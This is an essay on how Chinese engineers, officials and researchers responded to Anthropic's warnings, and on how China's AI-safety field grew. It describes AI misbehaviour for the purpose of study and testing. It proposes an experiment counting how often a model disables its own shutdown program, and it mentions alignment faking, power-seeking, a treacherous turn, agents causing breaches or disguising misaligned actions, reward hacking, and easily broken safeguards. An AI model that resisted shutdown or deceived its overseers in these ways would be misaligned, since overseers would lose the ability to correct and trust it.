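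American companies have also profited from talk of a Chinese threat. Transformer describes how Palantir and Scale AI pressed for a larger Pentagon AI budget to counter China, and each won lucrative government contracts. Scale's Alexandr Wang told a congressional subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. He later wrote "Superintelligence Strategy" with Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, and Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety had published the extinction statement. The essay discusses how countries might deter one another from building superintelligence. Most safety researchers have nothing to do with defence contracts, but a reader in Beijing who sees these names together could understandably think they do.

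### Liu Shengyu's essay

A day or two after Amodei's essay, a DeepSeek engineer named Liu Shengyu posted an essay on WeChat titled, roughly, "I have no choice but to bury my talent in yesterday". Liu writes kernels, the small programs that make a chip carry out a model's calculations quickly, and had written an important one for DeepSeek's new V4.1 model. He expected AI to match him at this within a year, so each improvement he made brought his replacement closer. He carried on because other companies would build the same thing if he stopped. Zhang (2026) translates his conclusion in the ChinaTalk article *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*: "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too."

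Liu thought AI might lead either to communism, with far higher living standards for everyone, or to the world of the video game *Cyberpunk 2077*, where a few companies control the best technology. He didn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to supply advanced AI openly and cheaply, and he especially did not want Anthropic to control AGI. "To put it dramatically", he wrote, that would be as serious as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. He had stayed at DeepSeek because it gave its models away.

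The post received more than 100,000 reads and topped Zhihu's list of popular topics, according to *DeepSeek 刘胜与 《我不得不把才华埋葬在昨天》文章引热议* (杨, 2026), a report on the technology site DoNews. Zhang found the comments overwhelmingly supportive. Some people called Anthropic "techno-fascist", and others dismissed Amodei's talk of major risks as tired alarmism. Several prominent outlets covered the essay sympathetically, including the state-owned Yicai. DeepSeek did not comment in support of Liu, but it had not asked him to take the post down.

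On 15 September Liu added that he had meant to say goodbye to the days when he wrote kernels by hand, not to stress how unlikeable Anthropic was. His readers evidently cared more about Anthropic than he did. He also said the views were his own, not his employer's.

Liu believes that AI will become extremely powerful. Like American advocates of a pause, he describes a race that nobody can quit unilaterally, and he says that humans have never hesitated to destroy themselves. He disagrees with Amodei mainly about whose victory would be dangerous. He seems to know the arguments already, so translating more of them would probably not change his mind.

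Liu's principles also suit his employer, DeepSeek. A columnist in DoNews' *“我希望革我自己命的人是我自己”，DeepSeek工程师拥抱AI加速恐惧* observes that open, cheap AI is both Liu's ideal and the company's way of competing with closed American models. The columnist adds that slowing down protects those in the lead but is suicide for anyone trying to catch up.

### A plan or a conviction?

Zhang thinks many Chinese readers look for a coordinated plan where there is sincere belief. At a machine-learning conference in Seoul, she told a Chinese acquaintance that Amodei prefers democracy to authoritarian rule, expects AI to multiply national power, and therefore wants democracies to stay ahead. The acquaintance, who worked closely with researchers and read their papers, found this explanation almost too simple to believe and asked whether there was really nothing else.

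She traces the sincerity partly to effective altruism, whose followers are used to acting on large moral arguments. Political analysts in Beijing read the same essays and posts as Americans, but look for the real motive in company accounts and opinion polls. Zhang attributes their suspicion to a conspiratorial outlook dating from the Mao years. Chinese technologists, by contrast, had thought they shared ideals and business sense with their American colleagues, and became angry when they realised that some of those colleagues saw themselves as fighting a new Cold War.

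Her account explains the tone of the quarrel better than its cause. A Chinese engineer could become convinced that Amodei is sincere and still object to losing access to chips. Sincerity might even make the quarrel harder to settle, because a company that believes a Chinese lead would endanger the world has less room to compromise than one that is only protecting its profits.

The suspicion of commercial motives is also partly justified. Restrictions that hold back Chinese developers help Anthropic, which competes with much cheaper Chinese models, and Zhang accepts that no company of that size acts only on ideals. But *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) notes that Anthropic also told investors about existential dangers in the prospectus for its listing. A company that had invented the danger to impress Washington would have little reason to tell potential shareholders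 about it. However, a prospectus has to disclose risks, and some investors may take the danger as a sign of how powerful the product is.

Americans make some of the same accusations. In December, Sina Finance published an article about a departing Anthropic researcher who was no longer sure the company made the world better. The researcher feared that Anthropic, though founded for safety, was speeding up the whole industry by insisting that it had to lead. The Chinese headline used a crude idiom for wanting to have it both ways.

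### How representative was the anger?

The online reaction shows that hostility to Anthropic was common and respectable among people who follow Chinese AI closely, but not what share of researchers felt it. WeChat doesn't display exact read counts above 100,000, but even several times that many reads would be a tiny fraction of China's more than a billion internet users. Zhihu's list measures attention, which an outrageous comparison easily attracts. People who disagreed also had little to gain by defending an American company in public. Lawfare describes how reprisals have made criticism of state surveillance rare in China. Defending Anthropic is different, but people used to watching what they say may be cautious about that too.

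Lin's interviews showed less anger than Zhang's comment threads. She found that most of the AI community, including people who work on safety, was indifferent to the American panic, and that state media and nationalist commentators were the loudest voices. Both reports could be accurate, because angry people are more likely to post.

Chinese coverage had been much friendlier a few months earlier. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) reports a study of 61 Chinese items about four Western essays, including "AI 2027" and Amodei's January essay. The researcher classed 85% as neutral. One popular WeChat account called Amodei "gentle and elegant", and Zhihu threads about his essay drew nearly 280,000 views. In July a business commentary, ifeng's *国内谁最可能对标Anthropic* (2026), discussed which company might become China's Anthropic, and described Chinese companies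 as furthest behind Anthropic in social influence and public credibility.

But many of those readers had seen an edited version of Amodei's views. Only 18% of the items about his January essay mentioned competition between the United States and China. A financial news site translated nearly all of the essay but left out the paragraph that singled out the Party as a threat, and a recruitment firm replaced "CCP" with "large state entities". The study concluded in May that Western safety ideas could reach Chinese readers without deliberate outreach. In September Amodei's views on China were the news, so editors could no longer leave them out. Some of the earlier sympathy may have depended on those omissions.

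### Is loss of control an American problem?

The engineers and safety specialists Lin interviewed knew about the existential risks but for now regarded loss of control as an American problem. They were more concerned with catching up. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to pose the dangers that worried American companies, and said Chinese developers might need to speed up.

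If Chinese models are only a few months behind, this reassurance will not last long and may already be out of date. Lin reports that agents built by leading laboratories in both countries caused a series of security breaches over the summer. In a column about a breach by Moonshot's Kimi K3, Thorbecke argues that such incidents make it harder to treat the alarm as an American obsession.

Some people also trust the state to deal with an AI that misbehaves. Lily Kuo of the New York Times writes in *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026, reprinted in The Straits Times) that Beijing could respond to a rogue AI by pulling the plug, blacking out the internet and detaining those responsible. China's government can close a company or a data centre faster than most governments could, but it cannot recall an open-weight model from computers abroad. It also has to notice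 the problem before it can act, and an AI that made the "treacherous turn" Huang and Gao's group described would give it no warning.

Kuo's article also mentions a cultural difference, that Chinese people see AI as part of nature while Westerners expect an apocalypse. Such a broad claim is hard to test, and the Chinese scientists who signed the extinction statement are evidence against it.

Chinese officials worry more about what people will do with AI. *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China* (Thorbecke, 2026) summarises an essay that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published on 13 September. Chen worried most that deepfakes, influence operations and "cognitive warfare" could damage social stability, and then about cyberattacks that steal sensitive information. He did not mention extinction. Losing a job is a more ordinary worry, and many readers took Liu's essay as a story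 about that, whatever he intended. Still, the New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* (2026) found high levels of optimism among both policymakers and the public.

Support for open models is another reason to resist American proposals. If the main danger is that a few companies will control AI, as Liu believes, then publishing the models looks like a safety measure. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) adds that Chinese developers promote open-weight models partly because security teams can inspect and modify them for defensive work. But anyone can remove a published model's safeguards, and the developer can't recall the model. Open release also weakens a monopoly without ending it, because running the largest models takes a lot of hardware, so whoever owns the most chips still benefits most. People who fear a monopoly more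 than an accident can reasonably accept these risks and limits.

### Chinese experts who share the worry

In the same month that the Chinese government accused Amodei of fearmongering, it published an updated safety framework warning that AI might begin to accelerate its own development. ChinaTechNews' *China's Strategic Response to AI Escaping Human Control* (2026) reports that official frameworks had covered loss of control in 2024 and 2025, and that China was turning their principles into rules for AI agents. Beijing's public hostility to American warnings is therefore a poor guide to the risks its own specialists are preparing for.

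Xiao Qian of Tsinghua, who had proposed ways for the two governments to communicate about AI incidents, shares the concern and doesn't expect the distrust to disappear. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026), published nine days before Amodei's essay, she found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without official talks while incidents multiplied. She wanted practical cooperation to continue alongside competition.

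Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, told his staff in a July letter that the company would focus on long tasks, autonomous agents, fully self-directed training and safety governance. TMTPost's *中国最像Anthropic的公司，要移走"三座大山"*, which reported the letter, calls Zhipu the Chinese company most like Anthropic. Like Anthropic's, Zhipu's goals are in tension. Its chief executive signed the Beijing red lines, which forbid AI to improve itself without explicit human approval and help, so Zhipu will have to decide how much human involvement fully self-directed training allows.

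Gao Wen, who co-wrote the 2021 article on AGI risk, rejected American calls for a slowdown at a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December 2026, saying that "development is paramount" (Faisal, 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*). He wanted regulators to make AI trustworthy without holding the technology back. Gao may see no contradiction between this position and the article, since he still considered AGI distant in 2024. He has understood the argument about AGI risk for at least five years and still opposes a slowdown, which is discouraging for people who expect researchers who understand it to support a pause.

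### Could foreign money provoke a crackdown?

Some effective altruists who want more safety research in China are wary of funding it. If a large American foundation gave millions of dollars to Chinese student groups, think tanks and testing organisations, the government could see this as a foreign attempt to slow down one of its most important industries. It might then suppress safety work in general, including work without foreign funding.

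Lao Mein's proposal to hire Chinese researchers with Western money would face this problem. Paying ten graduates might escape notice, but the plan was meant to change elite opinion and eventually policy, which would alarm a security official. The objectors fear a stronger version of the concern about foreign ties that helped to halt the fellowship at New York University's Shanghai campus.

No crackdown on AI safety groups is publicly known, but the caution may still have been necessary, since the known foreign grants were small and some groups kept themselves hidden. The subject as a whole is probably in less danger now, because the Party has its own safety frameworks and could hardly ban the topic as a foreign import, but a small group with an American donor is still vulnerable.

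If Washington announced a huge national AI project to defeat China, Chinese leaders might copy it. Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness" argues for such a project, and AI Frontiers estimates that it had hundreds of thousands of Chinese readers. Safety advocates who want to influence Beijing may therefore do more good by arguing in Washington against an AI race than by funding a reading group in Wuhan.

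People who accept this objection are in an awkward position, because they want Chinese researchers to reach a conclusion independently but also want to help them reach it. Helping secretly would be the worst solution, because hiding foreign sponsorship to make an idea seem home-grown is close to the definition of an influence operation, and exposure would confirm existing suspicions.

The paradox is easier to resolve if independence means having one's own reasons. A mathematician who checks each step of a foreigner's proof has an independent reason to believe the theorem, even though someone else supplied the proof. Repeating an experiment also provides an independent reason, but being paid a salary does not, because onlookers can always suspect that the researcher holds the opinion to keep the job.

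### Evidence that anyone can check

This is why some of the same people would prefer public demonstrations of AI misbehaving to more essays and translations. Chinese engineers who distrust Anthropic could run the experiments these people have in mind, which would show a model pretending to share its trainers' goals, gathering power as a step towards some other aim, or helping a would-be terrorist.

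Researchers could give an open-weight Chinese model a long task on an isolated computer, tell it that a program will shut it down before it finishes, and count how often it disables the program. They could then repeat the test with the shutdown set for after the task is done. If the model interferes in 12% of runs in the first version and never in the second, the threat to its task is probably the cause. If the researchers publish the instructions, the code and every log, a sceptical laboratory at Tsinghua can repeat the first version. If the 12% rate is right, the laboratory has a 92% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once in 20 runs, and about a one in 350,000 chance of missing it in 100 runs.

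A recent security demonstration shows why this can work. In early September, Calif, a company in Palo Alto, showed how attackers might use AI tools in a major breach of WeChat, on which much of daily life in China depends. Thorbecke thinks the demonstration was enough to seriously worry officials in Beijing. Calif confirmed that WeChat's owner, Tencent, had reduced the risk, which Tencent could do without agreeing with anyone about superintelligence. But technology companies routinely fix security holes, and this one involved human attackers. Responding to a demonstration of loss of control would take more, because there may be no simple fix.

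Sceptics could also accept the result but reject the conclusion. They might say that the test was contrived, that engineers should train the behaviour out, or that a small model's misconduct is weak evidence of how future models will behave. Repeating the test on newer and larger models would address some of these objections, particularly if the behaviour became more common or harder to remove. Some experiments should stay private, since a full record of a model helping to design a weapon would help anyone trying to build one.

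Much of the most alarming evidence comes from closed American models, which Chinese researchers find hard to examine. One complaint in the ifeng commentary is that American export restrictions and identity checks have made Anthropic's best models even harder to access. Tests on Chinese open-weight models avoid this problem. Concordia already runs and publishes tests of Chinese models from Beijing, whereas a foreign laboratory doing the same might seem to be attacking a competitor. Such tests would not settle the argument over chips, because an engineer could see a model disable its own shutdown program and still agree with Liu that Anthropic is the last company that should control it.

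## Is there now a safety field in China, and did outreach create it?

In 2023 Lao Mein looked for an AI-safety field in China and saw none. By April 2026 Chinese researchers were publishing almost two papers a day on the safety of the most advanced AI, according to Concordia AI's count. Outreach doesn't necessarily explain this growth, because Chinese scientists were also reading about the subject on their own and responding to ChatGPT and to the Communist Party's priorities.

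### Counting the papers

In its July 2026 report, Concordia counted 57 Chinese papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025. It also identified 28 key research groups, 20 of them at universities, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). Shanghai AI Laboratory co-wrote about one paper in ten.

In the 2024 edition of *The State of AI Safety in China*, Concordia counted preprints and papers with substantial contributions from Chinese authors if they dealt with large general-purpose models or AI for scientific research. The topics ranged from alignment and interpretability to watermarking, deepfake detection and attacks that get a model to ignore its rules. Concordia called a group "key" if one of its researchers was among the last two or three authors, who usually direct the work, on at least three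 such papers.

Some of this research addresses risks close to those that worried Bostrom. A team at Tianjin University built a test for power-seeking and self-awareness in language models. According to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), Chinese researchers published many papers in spring 2026 on agents that put finishing a task ahead of safety or disguised misaligned actions as legitimate ones. Other papers in the count have little to do with loss of control. One Shanghai benchmark, for example, tests whether models respect Chinese values such as harmony.

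"Chinese" is also a loose label. The 2024 list of key groups included Microsoft Research Asia, which belongs to an American company, and a ByteDance team whose safety researchers worked in the United States.

Counts from two months are weak evidence of a trend. If papers appeared at random and at the same underlying rate in both months, two counts totalling 93 would differ by 21 or more about 4% of the time. But researchers post many papers around the same conference deadlines, so unusually busy months are more common than this calculation assumes. If the deadlines doubled the variance, a gap that large would occur about 14% of the time.

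The longer record is more convincing. Concordia found an average of six papers a month over seven months in 2023, then nearly 15 a month over the next six months. The count for April 2026 was more than nine times the 2023 average, and deadlines can't explain that increase.

The rule about large models may explain part of the increase, though. A professor who tested small image-recognition models in 2022 and language models in 2026 would have entered the count without changing research topics. Chinese AI research as a whole has also grown, so the share of papers on safety would be a better measure than the number.

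Concordia promotes the field it measures, so it has a reason to find growth. But it published its 2024 dataset, and that year it cut its list of key groups from 13 to 11 after raising the standard for inclusion. A reader of *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* did a rough independent check using Georgetown University's map of scientific literature. The reader found only eight clusters of AI safety research in which more than a tenth of the papers were Chinese. Most of the ones the reader described were about robustness, explainability or safe reinforcement learning. This fits the old complaint that Chinese researchers prefer established engineering problems to questions about an AI's goals. But Concordia found in 2024 that alignment had become the most popular topic, and a map built from older papers would be slow to show that change.

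### Jobs and money

China now has far more safety researchers than the 10 to 20 jobs Lao Mein guessed at in 2023. If each of the 28 groups had only five people working on safety, there would be 140, though many would be students who will have to find jobs after they graduate.

Nick Corvino, who helped survey elite Chinese students, argued in ChinaTalk in October 2026 that few full-time posts exist outside established institutions. He wrote that independent safety researchers had "basically no money". Commercial safety firms can only do work that a customer will pay for.

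China has plenty of charitable money. EconoTimes cites an estimate that Chinese charities received 151 billion yuan in 2023, about three-quarters of it from companies, and that 14.6 billion went to scientific research. Nobody publishes the share for AI safety. A thousandth of the research money would be about $2 million, twice the upper estimate of the cost of hiring the ten graduates Lao Mein wanted. It is difficult to get donors to fund people without an institution. Since 2023, the Charity Law has also stated that charitable work upholds the Party's leadership.

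A field like this can grow quickly when professors and officials approve of it, but it has little room for someone like the young Yudkowsky, who worked for years on a problem that universities ignored. If official interest in loss of control over AI faded, Chinese researchers would have few other places to continue working on it.

### The China AI Safety and Development Association

Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes, government bodies that study and test advanced models, at the Bletchley summit in November 2023. China launched its counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, during the Paris AI summit in February 2025.

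The association is a coalition of existing institutions, including Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. Singer and colleagues were most surprised to find the China Center for Information Industry Development, a body under the industry ministry that has little connection to AI and helps run the national semiconductor association. They suggest that it either handles administration or represents industry's interests. The association's leaders include Andrew Yao, Xue Lan, Zeng Yi and Zhou Bowen. Fu Ying has been its main public spokesperson, although its website did not list her in 2025.

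The government chose a coalition, which meant it did not have to pick one of the several groups competing to become the national institute. Websites had appeared that claimed to represent the institute. Canada and France had already formed similar networks.

When Singer and colleagues studied the association in June 2025, it had no apparent staff, research teams or budget of its own. The British institute, by comparison, had more than 100 full-time staff and £50 million a year. The Chinese association's website was only in English, and its English name puts safety before development, reversing the order in its Chinese name. All this suggests the association's main job was to represent China abroad.

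*Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, which the same researchers published in AI Frontiers that October, found little change. The association still lacked staff and money, although an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, the powerful economic planning agency, had publicly confirmed that the government backed it. At the World AI Conference in July, the association had hosted well-attended panels where Chinese and foreign experts discussed how countries might verify each other's AI safety claims. Many in the audience were probably hearing these ideas for the first time.

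In 2026 other bodies took on more of the domestic work. A new national working group on AI safety standards, chaired by Zhou Bowen, first met on 31 March. According to AI Safety in China, Concordia's newsletter, he asked its members to anticipate frontier risks and explore how countries could recognise each other's test results. One of his four deputies, Wei Kai, is another of the association's leaders. The others come from the national computer emergency centre, a research institute of the police ministry and a centre that evaluates information security, so the group's membership reflects both meanings of *anquan*, safety and security. The national standards committee's priorities for 2026 likewise include both the safety of AI agents and the protection of personal data.

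Wei works at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which also invited companies to register their models for safety assessments in June and July 2026. The academy planned to issue certificates and publish the results, according to ChinAI, Jeffrey Ding's newsletter of translations. Participation is voluntary, and a certificate for secure coding is little evidence that a model will stay under human control. But a national standard, or a test that competitors have passed, is harder for a Chinese developer to ignore than a panel discussion.

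Singer and colleagues had predicted that the association's main effect would be to give its leading members more influence. Zhou's appointment fits that prediction, though he already ran one of the country's main AI laboratories and might have been chosen anyway.

### What senior scientists have said

Chinese scientists must stay within limits set by the Party, so their public statements do not always show what they believe. They can speak more freely on subjects where the leadership has not settled on a position. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* doubts that warnings about AI are mainly a show for foreigners, since most of the speeches and articles it examines were in Chinese, and many were for audiences in China. The paper finds it more plausible that some scientists want to look farsighted.

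Huang Tiejun was writing about superhuman machines in 2015, so he is the hardest to accuse of following a fashion. He has consistently expected AGI around 2045. In 2023 he signed the open letter calling for a six-month pause, and in an interview two years later he claimed, implausibly, that the letter was why GPT-5 had not appeared. In the same interview he argued for stronger defences instead of slower development, saying that people worried about a sharp spear should build a better shield. He has also called for investment in handling risks to match the passion for development, though his own institute has never come close to doing this.

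Zhou Bowen came to the subject later, but his laboratory has done more work on it. His "45-degree law" holds that safety and capability should improve at the same rate, so that a graph of one against the other is a diagonal line. The accompanying plan mostly lists research areas without explaining how they would make AGI safe. One of the laboratory's main papers on building safe AI from the start uses fairly standard training methods.

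In 2022, before ChatGPT existed, Zhang Bo of Tsinghua said people had already lost control of very crude machines, though they had expected this to happen only when machines became about as intelligent as humans. He has since warned of catastrophe if AI develops "subjective consciousness". He also thinks a machine needs some freedom to be intelligent, which would make complete control impossible. His post at RealAI gives him a commercial reason to stress these dangers.

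Yao has been the bluntest, telling the World AI Conference in 2024 that people had found a way to create a far more powerful species and that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". A year later, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, Zheng Nanning warned at the same conference that AI could escape control by improving itself. Zheng had briefed the Politburo on AI three months earlier.

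These men are unusually vocal, so their views tell us little about the average Chinese AI scientist. Gao Wen understands the danger and still opposes a slowdown. AI Safety in China reported that a major state-affiliated think tank accepted in late 2025 that AGI might escape control, but gave the problem medium-to-low priority because it considered this unlikely to happen soon. Senior Chinese scientists can now say that AI might destroy humanity without seeming eccentric, but the government can listen to them and still put other problems first.

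### What elite students think

Corvino and Li's survey gives a better idea of what younger people think. In spring 2024 they asked 510 students at Tsinghua and 518 at Peking University whether AI would do more good than harm, whether the government should regulate it, which dangers worried them most and what might cause human extinction.

Most students expected AI to do more good than harm. About 85% wanted the government to regulate it, and about 60% thought developing it safely would require cooperation between China and the United States. But when students rated possible causes of extinction, AI came last, behind nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and natural disasters. Among harms from AI, surveillance worried them most.

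Support for regulation is therefore poor evidence that students accept the argument about loss of control, because they may have wanted rules for privacy or false information. Their worry about surveillance at least suggests that they were not simply repeating what officials would like to hear. The sample leaves out engineers who work at DeepSeek or Alibaba. It also predates the 2026 security incidents involving AI agents, so opinions may have changed.

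### What the companies do

Chinese developers have promised more on safety than they have shown they are doing. In December 2024, 17 of them, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed domestic safety commitments that closely resemble those companies had signed in Seoul. They renewed the commitments in slightly stronger form in Shanghai the next July, but DeepSeek did not take part. AI Frontiers found in October 2025 that none of the Chinese companies that had signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them. Companies in other countries had also complied unevenly.

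Leading Chinese AI companies rarely publish safety test results. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), the Californian research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine of these companies had released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found safety results for 31 models (3.6%), only nine of which had results by launch, and no safety disclosure for 813.

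The percentage may make the companies look worse than they are. It covers nearly six years of releases and gives minor models the same weight as a company's best. Companies may also test in private, and Chinese rules require some testing before release, though mainly for forbidden content. Counting only each company's strongest model each year would be fairer, but it would still reflect badly on DeepSeek. Its V3.2 model came close to the best American models in late 2025, and Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* found no sign that the company had tested it for safety before release.

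Outsiders can test the models directly. In his Cognitive Revolution account of a trip to China, Nathan Labenz compares Concordia's results for 47 leading models with FAR.AI's work. Both put OpenAI and Anthropic ahead on safety, and FAR.AI found the safeguards of Chinese models the easiest to break. Labenz adds that most of the difference between American and Chinese developers disappears when those two companies are excluded. Weak safeguards are common in both countries.

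Some companies changed their conduct in autumn 2026. The clearest case is Moonshot, which removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Next Web reported in October, in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Few developers willingly make a product worse at something customers can measure, so this is better evidence of concern than a signature. Yet the model Moonshot released was still much better at hacking than its predecessor, which had scored 33%. Moonshot also published the weights, which lets anyone with suitable material try to train the missing skill back in.

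Concordia's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, also covered a staged release of Zhipu's GLM-5.3, a new safety department at ByteDance and DeepSeek's work against reward hacking by agents. The companies had several reasons to act. Agents had caused security breaches that summer, including one that involved an earlier Kimi model. The Chinese government was introducing export controls on AI. Maxwell reports that the US government was considering disclosure rules for American companies that use Chinese models. Such rules could hurt Chinese developers with a reputation for poor safety. In *The AI arms race has a new front*, Thorbecke (2026) argued on 1 December that China's industry was finding it harder to treat safety as a minor concern. Nothing public shows that translations, courses or dialogues led to Moonshot's decision.

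### Four possible causes

Outreach is one explanation for the growth of Chinese safety work. The others are that Chinese scientists read the same literature without help, that ChatGPT and its successors frightened or inspired them, and that the state wanted the work done. More than one of these causes could have contributed, but each should have left different evidence.

Independent reading best explains who spoke up early. Huang's 2015 article came three years before the outreach began, and he and Gao were citing Bostrom in English by 2021. ChinAI describes Chinese scholars and policymakers as very well informed about developments abroad, and an AI Frontiers study of media coverage estimates that "AI 2027" and Amodei's January essay each reached more than a million Chinese readers. Zhou introduced his 45-degree law soon after the testing nonprofit METR published a similar graph. If he got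 the idea from METR, he could have read it on METR's website.

Huang and his colleagues already knew the argument in 2021, so reading about it does not explain the timing of the growth. The growth came after ChatGPT, when language models gave researchers something to test and made AGI seem less remote. Concordia's figures cannot show how large this effect was, because they begin in April 2023, several months after ChatGPT's release, and count mainly work on large models, of which China had few before then.

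State priorities came too late to start the increase, since the monthly number of papers had already more than doubled by spring 2024, before the Third Plenum that July. Official support probably helped sustain the growth, because the state backs the universities and Shanghai AI Laboratory, where much of the work takes place. Professors looking for grants would also have noticed when a Politburo study session in April 2025 spoke of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems to monitor AI, give warnings and respond to emergencies.

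Official support also limits what researchers can do. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that the Party's aim of using AI to build national strength severely constrains companies and scientists. Xi said during his September visit to Washington that AI must remain under human control, but neither government agreed to slow anything down (Lee, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, 2026). It is safer for researchers to study how to control AI than to campaign for a pause. The worry behind a policy is also not always clear. In DigiChina's *Forum* on Xi's speech in Shanghai last summer, one contributor could not tell whether possible limits on access to Chinese open models reflected fear of misaligned AI or of losing know-how.

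Outreach has the best claim to credit where named people did specific work. Concordia co-wrote the 2025 risk framework and tests Chinese models against it. Kwan Yee Ng helped to write the International AI Safety Report. Huang signed the 2023 pause letter organised by Max Tegmark's Future of Life Institute. Courses and fellowships may have influenced many more people, but no public record connects their students with the papers Concordia counts. Most leaders of the 2024 groups were established scientists. Eight of the 11 groups had a leader who had been nominated for a best-paper award at a major conference or was among the most cited 2% in their subject. A reading group is unlikely to have made these leaders researchers, although it could have suggested a new topic to their students.

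| Development | Most likely main cause | Known link to the outreach |
|---|---|---|
| Early warnings, 2015–2021 | Independent reading | Slight |
| More papers from 2023 | ChatGPT and later models | Concordia's courses, with unknown effect |
| Companies' commitments, 2024 | The Seoul commitments, adapted by a Chinese industry alliance | Concordia has advised the alliance |
| China AI Safety and Development Association, 2025 | Foreign institutes and senior Chinese experts | The extinction statement, dialogues and Tegmark |
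| Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, 2025 | Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia | Direct |
| Moonshot's changes, 2026 | Probably security incidents, regulation and business | None known |

A comparison with other countries would help to separate the effect of outreach from that of ChatGPT. Researchers could apply Concordia's rules to papers from Japan and South Korea and see whether safety's share of AI research rose as quickly there. They could also ask the senior authors in China's 28 groups what first interested them in safety, and check the answers against older papers and course lists. If most had never met anyone from Concordia or an effective altruist group, the case that outreach created the field would depend on a few institutions.

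### Carnegie's account of how the idea travelled

The association has the best-documented history of these developments. Singer and colleagues, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, credit it to "policy entrepreneurs", people who promote an idea within a political system and wait for a chance to get it adopted. After the extinction statement and the Bletchley summit made the subject respectable, these people had the new British and American institutes as models.

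At BAAI's conference in June 2024, comments by Tegmark, who is from the communities behind the outreach, led several Chinese panellists to say they would like a Chinese institute. He can't have been the only influence, because Zeng Yi announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" that same month. Some people took the Third Plenum in July as a sign that the leadership might support such a body. In September, Zeng's speech at the United Nations included a slide naming a China AI Development and Safety Research Network. The association appeared in Paris five months later.

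This history supports the claim that foreign ideas and meetings mattered. China would be very unlikely to have created a counterpart to the safety institutes if no other country had one. The extinction statement also came from the AI safety movement, so the movement had some influence in China even where it had not set out to reach the country.

It gives less support to the kind of outreach that Benjamin Todd and Lao Mein argued about. The British government invited China to Bletchley, and a former vice minister and a Turing Award winner had more access to Chinese officials than any foreign-funded student group could get. Singer and colleagues think the Chinese government probably backed the association mainly to gain a place in international discussions. Concern for safety helped produce the proposal, but the government may have accepted it for another reason. That would explain why the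 association could represent China in Paris but had no staff to test models.

The account relies partly on dozens of interviews, and people who helped create an institution may exaggerate how much their efforts mattered. But the order of public events fits the account, and the industry alliance's commitments are a second case of Chinese institutions adapting a foreign idea. Singer and colleagues conclude that foreigners should focus less on formal structures and more on creating conditions in which China can adopt shared technical ideas for its own reasons.

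### The forecast for 2028

Lao Mein also predicted in 2023 that nothing would change in the next five years. The prediction has already proved wrong about China, with more than a year left. Chinese researchers publish many times more safety papers than they did then, the standards committee has a working group on AI safety, and at least one leading company has accepted a worse benchmark score to make its model less dangerous.

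It has held up much better as a criticism of the movement's field-building. Independent researchers still have almost no money, and most safety work takes place in universities and state-backed laboratories. Apart from Concordia, the movement's own groups remain small.
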